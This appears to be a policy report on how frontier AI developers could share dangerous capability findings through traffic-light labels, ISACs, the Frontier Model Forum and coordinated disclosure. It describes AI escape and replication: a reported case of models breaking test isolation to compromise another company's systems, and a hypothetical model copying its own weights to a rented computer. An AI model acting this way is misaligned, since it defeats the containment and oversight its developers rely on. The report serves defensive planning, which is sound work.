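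Government recipients can share AMBER information even more widely, because FIRST counts stakeholders and constituents as clients for teams with national responsibility. CISA limits this to those that have a legal agreement with it, while Singapore's agency lets a regulator share AMBER information with the companies it regulates. Alder might want this wider sharing later, once hospitals and banks have something specific to do.

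AMBER+STRICT works well for Brook. CISA allows recipients to use information with this label to protect outsiders as long as they do not share the document. Brook's engineers can therefore fix the program and release an update, but Brook needs Alder's permission to show its largest customers why they should install it quickly.

AMBER+STRICT is harder to apply inside a large technology group, because CISA does not let a recipient pass information under that label to a parent company or subsidiary without permission. If Alder sent a replication warning only to a group's AI laboratory, the warning might never reach the group's cloud business, where staff could look for copies of the model. Alder would have to name both the laboratory and the cloud business as recipients.

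RED would cause more trouble. If Alder telephoned a rival's head of safety and marked the call RED, the head of safety could not brief the engineers who would have to run the test. Desiderá writes in her slides that RED "cannot be used to protect an organization". Alder could address the report to all twelve members of the safety team, who could then discuss it with each other, but a colleague who joined the work a week later would need fresh permission. For its own material, ANSSI reads RED more loosely and lets a recipient inform a clearly identified internal team. That suits a safety team much better, but a sender using this reading would have to explain it to recipients who know only FIRST's definition.

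GREEN works for the hospital advice because the added wording defines the community. Frontier developers have no equivalent wording. If a source does not define the community, FIRST's default is everyone in cyber defence. A GREEN warning from Alder to its rivals could therefore circulate among security professionals worldwide, while an evaluator who works on AI safety but not on security might not qualify to receive it. Alder could avoid both problems by naming the companies and institutes it means to include.

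### AI assistants

FIRST's definitions do not mention AI tools, and a recipient who pastes a labelled report into a chatbot may be giving it to the company that runs the chatbot. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the most direct guidance in a policy it adopted in April. Its staff and contractors may not enter RED, AMBER+STRICT or AMBER information into AI tools, and may process sensitive information only with models that the European Commission runs internally. The ban does not name GREEN, but under a separate rule staff should avoid entering material that is neither theirs nor public.

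Other bodies have set similar restrictions. ISOO prohibits US agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems that do not meet the government's standards for protecting it. WaterISAC's *Responsible and Cautious AI Use Policy* (2026) bans AI note-takers from members' meetings and prohibits using AI to process messages between members. ISACs may not have a common rule yet. Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reported that the National Council of ISACs was only considering a working group on responsible use.

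ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* prohibit recipients from submitting PAP:AMBER or PAP:RED information to online analysis services that might share it, but allow them to store it on a properly isolated cloud service dedicated to investigation. The document does not discuss chatbots, but these services are a close parallel.

CISA blocks ChatGPT for its staff, but its acting director used it for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* describes the material he uploaded.

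A complete ban would be awkward for frontier developers, because their staff rely on AI models for much of their work and would want a model's help to reproduce Alder's test quickly. ENISA's exception suggests a workable rule that recipients could use a model running on their own systems, as long as they keep the conversations out of its training data. Alder would need to write that condition into its contracts, since no TLP colour conveys it. It would also need to tell the hospitals not to paste its advice into a rival's chatbot.

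### How people use labels in practice

Evidence on mislabelling is thin and mostly anecdotal. Rich Piazza of the research organisation MITRE wrote in an e-mail that many people on the committee that maintains STIX had only a rudimentary understanding of TLP (quoted by Keirstead, 2019, in the mailing-list thread *MarkingDefinition*). Members of that committee should know TLP better than most people.

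MM-ISAC's *Guide to Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, written for mining companies, warns that overly restrictive labels stifle sharing and urges members to choose the least restrictive label they can. In a survey reported in Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, practitioners ranked legal liability and sharing restrictions as the biggest obstacles to exchanging threat intelligence. The survey does not separate TLP labels from employers' rules or the law, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from overcautious labelling. None of these sources measures how often recipients violate a label's restrictions.

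There is better evidence that people neglect complicated schemes. *DisCTI* (2026) reports that only about 2 percent of events on a private-sector sharing platform run by CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg, are tagged with the sector they concern. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes the patchy adoption of STIX to its complexity and reports that free-form documents dominate. Pulsedive also found that practitioners mostly send ordinary files, such as plain text and spreadsheets, and that fewer than 40 percent use any one specialised format. Even PAP, which has only four colours, confused one user, who asked on GitHub how its WHITE level (now CLEAR) differed from GREEN and could find only two pages of documentation.

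This supports TLP's simplicity indirectly, since sector tags and data formats do different jobs from sharing labels. Kopriva offers more direct support, arguing that organisations classify information in incompatible ways and that, without a common label, a sender would have to attach its entire classification policy to every message. A developer warning three rivals and a government institute at once would face this problem.

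Alder can keep the label and get much of what IEP offers by adding two sentences beneath it, one naming who may see the information and one giving the date the restriction ends. Limits on training and product use need a contract that the recipients signed beforehand, and the FMF's agreement already restricts how its members may use what they receive.

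## Membership networks: ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum

A label sets how far recipients may pass a message on, but the sender still has to find recipients who will respect it. A membership network makes this easier by vetting organisations before they join, holding them to common rules and keeping a secure channel open between them. Frontier developers could use the ISACs, which mostly serve organisations that attackers target, or the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members build the models.

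### How an ISAC handles a report

FS-ISAC, which financial firms set up in 1999, is one of the oldest and strongest ISACs. Applicants must show that they belong to the financial sector, for example as a bank, insurer or payment company. Members accept operating rules that require them to obey TLP labels, and they pay a fee that rises with their size. The fees support the analysts and secure systems that members use.

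When a member finds a malicious file or signs of a break-in, it sends the details to the ISAC. It can stay anonymous, so that other members get the warning without learning which firm was attacked. The ISAC's analysts compare the report with others and judge how serious the threat is. They then send members an alert with a TLP label, advice on what to do and any technical indicators. If other members have seen the same attacker, they reply and the analysts update the alert.

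The method works best when one attacker goes after many members in turn. In September 2012, attackers linked to Iran began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic. The first banks attacked could describe the traffic to other FS-ISAC members, who then had time to prepare.

ISACs analyze threats as well as distribute warnings. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes their analysts' job as looking at every kind of threat a sector faces and telling members which to deal with first. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, also runs a technical committee and special interest groups where members often discuss attackers' use of AI. ISACs pass warnings to one another through the National Council of ISACs, so a developer's warning could quickly reach hospitals, banks and water companies, with different advice for each.

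Alder, the invented developer in the previous section, could not join a hospital ISAC as an ordinary member because it does not run hospitals. It would have to approach the ISAC as an outside supplier. FS-ISAC has a programme that lets major technology suppliers notify financial firms about flaws and outages. The hospital ISAC's analysts could turn Alder's warning into a list of urgent updates, but they probably couldn't check the finding, because their expertise is in attacks on hospitals and they have no access to Alder's unreleased model.

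### The state and local governments' ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, does the same work for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Federal funding let these governments join for free until it ended in September 2025, and MS-ISAC moved to paid membership.

A network that depends on fees can lose the members with the weakest defences just as the threat to them grows. A small town might leave an ISAC over a fee that a large bank would hardly notice. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). These governments most need a warning about a model like Mythos Preview, which AISI judged able to attack small, weakly defended networks. In *The AI Security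 Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) wrote that skilled attackers may once have thought targets in local government, water, energy and healthcare not worth the effort, but that automation will probably change that.

In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC. State and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. The pilot supplies a defensive tool rather than evaluation results, but it gives OpenAI a working relationship with an ISAC that it could later use to send a warning. However, MS-ISAC might find it awkward to issue a blunt warning about an OpenAI model if its members had come to rely on the company's technology.

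### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) connects the developers themselves. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which the FMF worked with members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections. During that year the FMF also tried smaller exchanges. It notified researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

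Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in frontier AI models. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share the identity of a suspected attacker, the attacker's methods and cyber threat indicators.
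- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Capability findings belong in the third category. The FMF does not name replication, but replication would be hard to exclude from model autonomy. The flaw that Alder's model found in Brook's file-transfer program fits none of the three categories well, because the first covers flaws in AI models, not those they find in other software. This gap does little harm, since Brook is the company that can repair the program.

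The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, and the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. The last column of the table gives this reference's own examples of how each use could apply to a hacking or replication finding.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers | Look for users who are trying to reproduce an attack |
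| Safe development of models | Change how it develops models to close known safety gaps, including by generating training data | Train a model to refuse the steps of an attack |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures | Plan how to shut down runaway copies of a model |
| Model evaluations | Improve safety tests, including automated tests and exercises by human attackers | Run the sender's test on its own next model |
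| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods | Block a jailbreak that unlocks hacking help |
| Safety research | Support research and independent evaluations | Study why one elicitation method works so well |
| Safety guidance | Revise internal policies and compliance procedures | Lower the threshold for stricter safeguards |
| Monitoring and detection | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Watch for a model that rents computers without permission |
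| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | Check how well it protects its model weights |

The permission to improve evaluations matters most for capability findings, because a rival that learns how Alder got its model to take over an office network can try the same method on its own model before release. The agreement also limits how members use the information, which TLP does not, so they may not use it to build a better coding product.

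The permission to generate training data is riskier. Alder's proposed contract barred recipients from training on its transcripts at all, whereas the FMF's terms allow some training to fix a safety gap. A company may find it hard to teach a model to recognise an attack without also teaching it something about how the attack works. Other members would also struggle to tell whether a rival's next model had improved because of shared material or the rival's own research.

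The FMF has an advantage in dealing with replication because its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud-computing businesses, and their staff could search for machines running unauthorised copies of a model. But the FMF has not published a rule on whether a member's AI researchers may pass a warning to the company's cloud division, which is the problem Alder faced with AMBER+STRICT.

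The FMF has described its other protections only in general terms. It says it built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange that protect members' intellectual property and keep it within antitrust law. It has not published details of encryption or sharing labels, or said who at each company may open a report.

### What the agreement has produced

In February 2026, nearly a year after the signing, the FMF announced that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the FMF called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that the exchange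 had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

These statements are evidence that the channel works for jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it works for capability findings. The February announcement implies that members shared all three categories, but its examples concern weaknesses in models and ways to protect them. Neither update describes a finding about hacking or autonomy. Mythos Preview would have been the obvious example. Anthropic announced it five weeks before the FMF published its May account, but the FMF did not mention whether Anthropic had warned the other five members through the agreement.

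Neither update gives the number of exchanges, the number of members that contributed or the time a warning took to reach the others. The updates also don't describe a penalty for members that misuse information or any outside check on compliance. The FMF has good reason to keep the contents secret, since publishing a dangerous finding would defeat the purpose of the agreement. But it could publish a yearly count for each category without exposing anything useful to an attacker. Until it does, outsiders must rely on statements from an organisation that the six companies support.

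In the best-known exchange among FMF members, described in news reports in April 2026, members shared information about rivals that used adversarial distillation to copy their models. Meserole warned Congress in June that any effort to protect critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against this copying. Members have commercial reasons to cooperate too, since each loses money if a competitor can cheaply imitate its model. By comparing suspicious accounts, they can catch a copier who spreads requests across several companies. The exchange resembles what banks do through FS-ISAC, and it is weak evidence of whether a member would tell the others that its own new model is dangerous.

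The companies most likely to release a comparable model without strong safeguards are not part of the agreement. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, are not members, nor are xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI are not members either, although Meserole notes that many developers have separate voluntary channels with CAISI. The FMF wrote in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May that it was exploring exchanges with governments. When Meserole testified in June, the FMF still had six members.

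The FMF should be able to expand to American and European developers. Adding Chinese companies would be harder, because members are unlikely to confide in foreign rivals they suspect of copying them. Yet members most need to know these companies' plans, because a restricted hacking finding loses most of its value when an open-weight developer catches up. The FMF can help members prepare for this but can do little to delay it.

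### The US government's planned AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a broader network, an AI-ISAC that the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. It would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses. The plan's wording concerns threats, so it leaves open whether developers would also submit results from their own tests.

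By the autumn, a private organisation was also using the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised an introductory webinar for 23 October. The organisation appears to have no connection with the government's plan.

On 3 February 2026, ten months after the FMF's agreement, senior CISA official Nick Andersen said government agencies were still discussing a draft memo with several options. He knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also hoped to design the centre well enough that the industry would not later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group".

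The administration then turned to software flaws. In June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing them. In *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw a resemblance to the AI-ISAC proposal and concluded that the administration was trying to build a lasting system for coordinating on AI-related cyber risk. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, and CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it. Later that month Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

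The two projects overlap less than the comparison suggests. Gold Eagle, as a repair clearinghouse, can accept a report of the flaw in Brook's program but has no obvious use for the finding that Alder's model can take over an office network. An AI-ISAC could at least circulate that finding.

In October President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in it. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA's absence also matters for the AI-ISAC, because CISA's parent department was supposed to lead that project and Andersen had been its public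 spokesman.

The task force set up one subcommittee to coordinate with private infrastructure operators and another for incident reporting and response. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described these as possible approaches, not adopted rules. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched since Andersen's remarks in February, and the task force has taken on some of the same work.

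### A new body or the existing ones

IT-ISAC opposed the AI-ISAC soon after the plan appeared, arguing that AI is one of many tools that attackers use and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or customised malware. Each sector's ISAC already understands how a threat affects its own members. Nothing prevents the government from sending the ISACs any intelligence it has today about attacks that use AI.

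Meserole also favours existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He wants policymakers to ensure that CAISI's arrangements with developers, the FMF's agreement and the ISACs can handle information about frontier models. He also wants clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Both he and IT-ISAC speak for organisations that a new centre might displace, but officials also have other existing channels. For instance, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information six months before the Action Plan.

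Supporters of a new body think the existing ones leave important gaps. Shaun Ee of the AI policy research group IAPS welcomed the AI-ISAC as a way to improve security early in the technology's development. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues in more detail for a different institution, an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange classified information. Companies would contribute capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign misuse, but withhold identifiable user records and trade secrets. In return, the government would supply intelligence about what malicious groups are trying to do, which would help developers decide which capabilities to test for.

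Hersman's example is a dispute from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow, and restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. She would bar the government from using information that companies give the centre for punishment or law enforcement. A developer that had watched the June dispute would probably want that guarantee before voluntarily reporting problems.

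Hersman's centre would be expensive to run and have a narrow membership. Security clearances take a long time, and only US citizens could receive them, so many of a company's researchers could not see the material. She proposes that the centre also issue versions of the material with the most sensitive details removed. She would begin with biological risks, because organisations already have better ways to share unclassified information about cyberattacks. Her argument is therefore weaker for hacking findings, the main concern here.

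A separate proposal would add AI to the 16 sectors that the US government recognises as critical infrastructure, giving AI companies the same standing as banks and power companies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the plan, which comes from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation and would put CISA in charge of the AI sector's cybersecurity. Recognised sectors get free federal services, including threat intelligence tailored to them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland-security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. The designation would mainly help the government protect AI companies from attackers, and would do less to help other people prepare for what those companies build.

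IT-ISAC has the better argument where attackers are already using AI. A hospital needs much the same defence against a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and its own ISAC is the right place to get advice. The argument does not extend to a test result from an unreleased model, because neither a sector ISAC nor a new AI-ISAC would learn of the result unless the developer volunteered it. Developers lack a dependable way to tell the existing networks about findings, and the government could arrange one through CAISI without waiting for a new institution.

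### When the hazard is a member's own product

ISACs developed in response to outside attackers. A bank that reports a break-in is a victim, and other banks can block the same attacker. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model has created the hazard. Its report shows competitors how far its research has progressed and may lead officials to question whether it should release the model at all. Other developers have no outside attacker to block, so they can only test and protect their own models.

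The OpenAI incident of July 2026 illustrates the difference. EconoTimes reports that during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is a member of the FMF but Hugging Face is not, so even a prompt warning to the other five members would not have reached the company that most needed it.

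Anonymity also protects members less in a small group. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an unsigned report could have come from almost any bank. In a group of six, a report that a member's unreleased model has completed a new hacking test would often identify the company, because the members follow one another's progress closely. Developers therefore have less of the protection that encourages banks to report embarrassing events.

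ISAC analysts can also check a report against similar ones from other members, since several banks may see the same malicious file within a day. But nobody outside Alder can confirm a result from its unreleased model unless Alder gives them access. The FMF could ask a government tester to repeat important results, but the agreement, as the FMF has described it, doesn't include this step.

IT-ISAC is a partial exception to the contrast, because technology companies also sell products whose flaws endanger other people. They have learned to cooperate anyway, which gives some reason to expect that AI developers will too. But a software company can usually announce a repair when it admits to a flaw, which Alder could not do.

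Membership networks suit some parts of a finding much better than others. Sector ISACs are good channels for defensive advice, provided that a developer supplies it and the most vulnerable organisations can afford to join. The FMF is well placed to circulate jailbreaks, test designs and elicitation methods among its six members, and its limits on use make it safer for this than a TLP label alone. The FMF also formally has a category for the central claim that a new model has become dangerous, but it has not yet published an example of a member using that category.

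## Disclosure through a central coordinator

The Frontier Model Forum can pass a warning only to companies that have joined it. A coordinator takes reports from anyone, works out who else needs to know, and manages the timing through to public disclosure. Computer-security professionals have used coordinators for decades in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the practice to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until no action remains and no one else needs to know.

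DARPA founded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar coordinator for dangerous AI capabilities.

### How CERT/CC handles a flaw

Suppose Brook, the invented maker of the file-transfer program, does not answer Alder's messages about the flaw that Alder's model found. Alder can report the flaw to CERT/CC through a web form. Analysts there try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack the time and staff. If they accept, they contact Brook and plan to publish after an embargo that normally ends 45 days after they first try to reach the company.

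During the embargo, CERT/CC helps Brook develop and test a repair. It also helps notify "downstream" companies, which have built Brook's code into their own products. Where possible, these companies receive the repair privately before the announcement. If Brook never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream companies itself, sends Brook a reminder and publishes anyway. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC shows a draft to Alder and Brook for comment. On the agreed day, all three can publish advisories that explain the flaw and how to install the repair.

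CERT/CC has the final say over its own publication, but Alder still owns the information and may disclose it at any time. The arrangement therefore works only as long as the finder thinks waiting is worthwhile.

The 45-day rule took effect on 9 October 2000 and applies whether or not a repair exists (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that if coordinators kept flaws quiet until a repair was ready, frustrated researchers would publish them to force the maker to act, often with a working attack. But large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and CERT/CC doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It will publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

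Before publishing a software flaw, CERT/CC shares it with anyone it trusts who can help address it. This often includes outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure that may be at risk, and makers whose products do not have the flaw. The equivalent for a capability finding would be to warn rival developers whose models do not yet have the capability.

AI is now shortening these embargoes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will give software makers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. It will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. Anthropic argues that models can help write fixes and that, when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will still negotiate more time for hard-to-update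 software, such as that in critical infrastructure.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that attackers can run the same models as defenders, so embargoes matter much less than they did, and that the scarce resource is now the work of deciding which reports are real. Open-source projects face a related problem because they do much of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the embargo ends. Anthropic's compromise seems the better response for now, because a short head start still helps a maker that can use it. But Anthropic profits from the models that create the pressure, and volunteer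 maintainers will bear much of the burden of the shorter deadlines.

### The 2024 proposal for AI capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues called their scheme Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities and based it partly on interviews with 66 experts. They took their definition of a dual-use capability from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, including offensive hacking and evading human control.

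The scheme has three roles. Finders discover the capability. They may be independent researchers or work for the developer, an outside evaluator such as METR or a government testing body. The coordinator receives their reports, judges how urgent each one is and passes the important ones on to defenders, who try to reduce the danger. Defenders include government agencies, other AI developers, cloud companies and specialised businesses such as makers of synthetic DNA.

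A federal agency would lead each of six working groups of defenders, covering chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, hacking, deception and manipulation, and model autonomy (including replication). The coordinator could then send a report to a whole group at once, and each agency would already know its partners. CISA would lead the hacking group. No existing agency was an obvious choice for autonomy, so a team inside the coordinator would lead that group.

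O'Brien and colleagues propose adapting a system that Carnegie Mellon developed and CISA uses for software flaws to decide how urgent a report is. Analysts consider how easily an attacker could automate an attack, how it would affect the public, and similar factors, then choose a response on a scale from "Track" to "Act". O'Brien and colleagues preferred this to a numerical severity score because it gives the recipient a course of action. They also wanted the categories tied to rough magnitudes, since one official might otherwise call a capability "high" risk if it could cause 10 deaths and another only if it could cause 1,000.

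Some of the experts interviewed worried that a coordinator reacting only to sudden jumps might miss a danger that grows a little with each model. They wanted closer and more continuous monitoring in the long run.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Of that, $6 million would go to staff, $1.5 million to technology, and $500,000 to outreach and training. They expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies that each tested their models about once a quarter. If every round of tests covered all six areas, those companies would send 120 to 240 reports a year, and whistleblowers and independent researchers would add more. At 1,000 reports, the coordinator would have about $8,000 for each one, which would be enough to read and forward it but probably not to repeat a difficult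 hacking evaluation.

### What a report contains

Under the proposal, a report would identify the developer, the evaluator and the model, and state how sensitive the information is. It would give a full account of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, including who took part and how extensive the testing was. It would also describe the developer's safeguards and emergency plans, along with the chips, computing time and data centres used to train the model. Some of this information, such as the names of individual testers, would stay with the coordinator or the head of the working group.

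The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques. O'Brien and colleagues considered these commercially sensitive and attractive to thieves, and defenders can do most of their work without them. But leaving out fine-tuning techniques causes a problem when fine-tuning is part of the elicitation method. If Alder had fine-tuned its model to reach 7 successes in 10 attempts, a rival that received the report could not repeat the test properly. The coordinator could record that Alder had used fine-tuning and for how many hours, and Alder could give the method directly to the rivals' evaluators under contract.

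### Why a government office and not an ISAC

O'Brien and colleagues wrote just after a group of senators suggested that Congress consider an ISAC for AI. They preferred a government office, mainly because the information bears on national security and needs strong protection, while ISACs are usually private. They also worried that an ISAC covering every kind of AI risk would receive so many reports that its staff would be slow to notice the few important ones.

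The options for housing the office included CISA, which had long experience of sharing information about cyber threats with companies. Another was the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, which had the technical expertise and was not a regulator, so companies might speak to it more freely. A third option was a private office modelled on CERT/CC. It would need no new law and could hire experts without waiting for security clearances.

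A government coordinator has a conflict of interest that CERT/CC does not. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them in their own operations. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires the US government to change how it decides which ones to keep secret. Officials who receive a report of a powerful hacking method could also be tempted to keep it secret for their own use. Alder might reasonably ask the government to promise in writing to use its report only for defence.

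### The proposal's hacking scenario

O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case much like Mythos Preview two years before it happened. Partway through training a model, a leading developer discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts how people can use it.

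Over the following months, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that operators can repair them. Policymakers also require American developers to guard their models better against theft. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities and tries to attack American infrastructure, but the attack achieves very little because operators have already repaired the most serious flaws.

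The scenario explains well why early notice helps, but it is optimistic about time. It gives defenders a year, and AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking suggests they might have about half that. The scenario also assumes that operators install the repairs. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that when the White House launched its Gold Eagle clearinghouse, analysts' main doubt was whether it could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find more of them.

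Another weakness is that nobody in the scenario warns rival developers. The proposal counts them among the defenders, and they have the most immediate use for the warning, since one of them may be training a similar model. A coordinator that followed the scenario literally would help protect the power grid while another company prepared to release a model with the same ability to the public.

### What happened to the legal basis

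Executive Order 14110 already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had used for limited surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a permanent reporting system based on that section might not survive a legal challenge, and urged Congress to pass a law instead.

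President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Lewis Brisbois notes, before courts could settle the question. Congress has not passed the law the authors wanted. The federal requirement they hoped to build on is gone, though other reporting duties now exist under state and European law.

The closest thing to adoption is the executive order behind Gold Eagle, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A separate part of the order, on the models themselves, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify,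 according to A&O Shearman.

This arrangement has some of the proposal's features. Officials can learn about a dangerous model before its release, and Tech Policy Press reports that selected "trusted partners" may get access to help protect critical infrastructure. But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A&O Shearman found no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The classified test covers hacking, so a developer with a worrying replication result would have no obvious reason to use this route.

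Gold Eagle is narrower still, and it cannot order a company to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had oversold the programme, although it might help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA's 2025 playbook covers incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems, so Alder could use it to report a jailbreak but not the discovery that its model can take over an office network.

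The US government therefore has a coordinator for flaws and a voluntary test for hacking ability, but no office that receives capability findings and sends them to everyone who could act. Compulsory disclosure looks unlikely under this administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

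### When an embargo on a capability should end

The analogy with software flaws is weakest at the end of the process, because a capability has no fix that would end the embargo. Alder, the closest equivalent to a vendor, can add safeguards to its own model or delay the release, but it cannot remove the same capability from a model that another company is training.

Independent discovery is normal for AI capabilities, since competing developers tend to reach similar levels within months. For software flaws, by contrast, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report of a flaw already under embargo among the things that can go wrong. A central coordinator would be unusually well placed to notice independent discoveries. If two developers reported the same capability within a few weeks, the coordinator would know that it would not stay secret much longer,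 while each developer might still believe that it was the only one to have found it.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learned of a capability, but they set no rule for when that time should end. Three events could mark the end.

| End point | Hacking finding | Replication finding |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are in place | The developer's service blocks requests for attacks, and the company can publish how well the safeguards work | The developer has secured its model weights and can detect a model that tries to copy them, but other companies' models may remain exposed |
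| Critical software is patched | Users have installed repairs for the flaws that the model found, so details of those flaws can become public | A patch closes only one route, so a better test is whether cloud companies can find and shut down a copy |
| A comparable model is released | Anyone can download a model that matches the result on the same test, so hiding the claim protects nobody | The same applies, but defenders must be ready before that day because nobody can recall the downloaded copies |

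Suppose that in 3 of 10 attempts, a later Alder model breaks out of a well-defended test network, copies its weights to a rented computer and starts a working copy there. This would go well beyond Palisade's published experiment. Alder reports the result to a coordinator, which tells three rivals, three cloud companies and a government tester.

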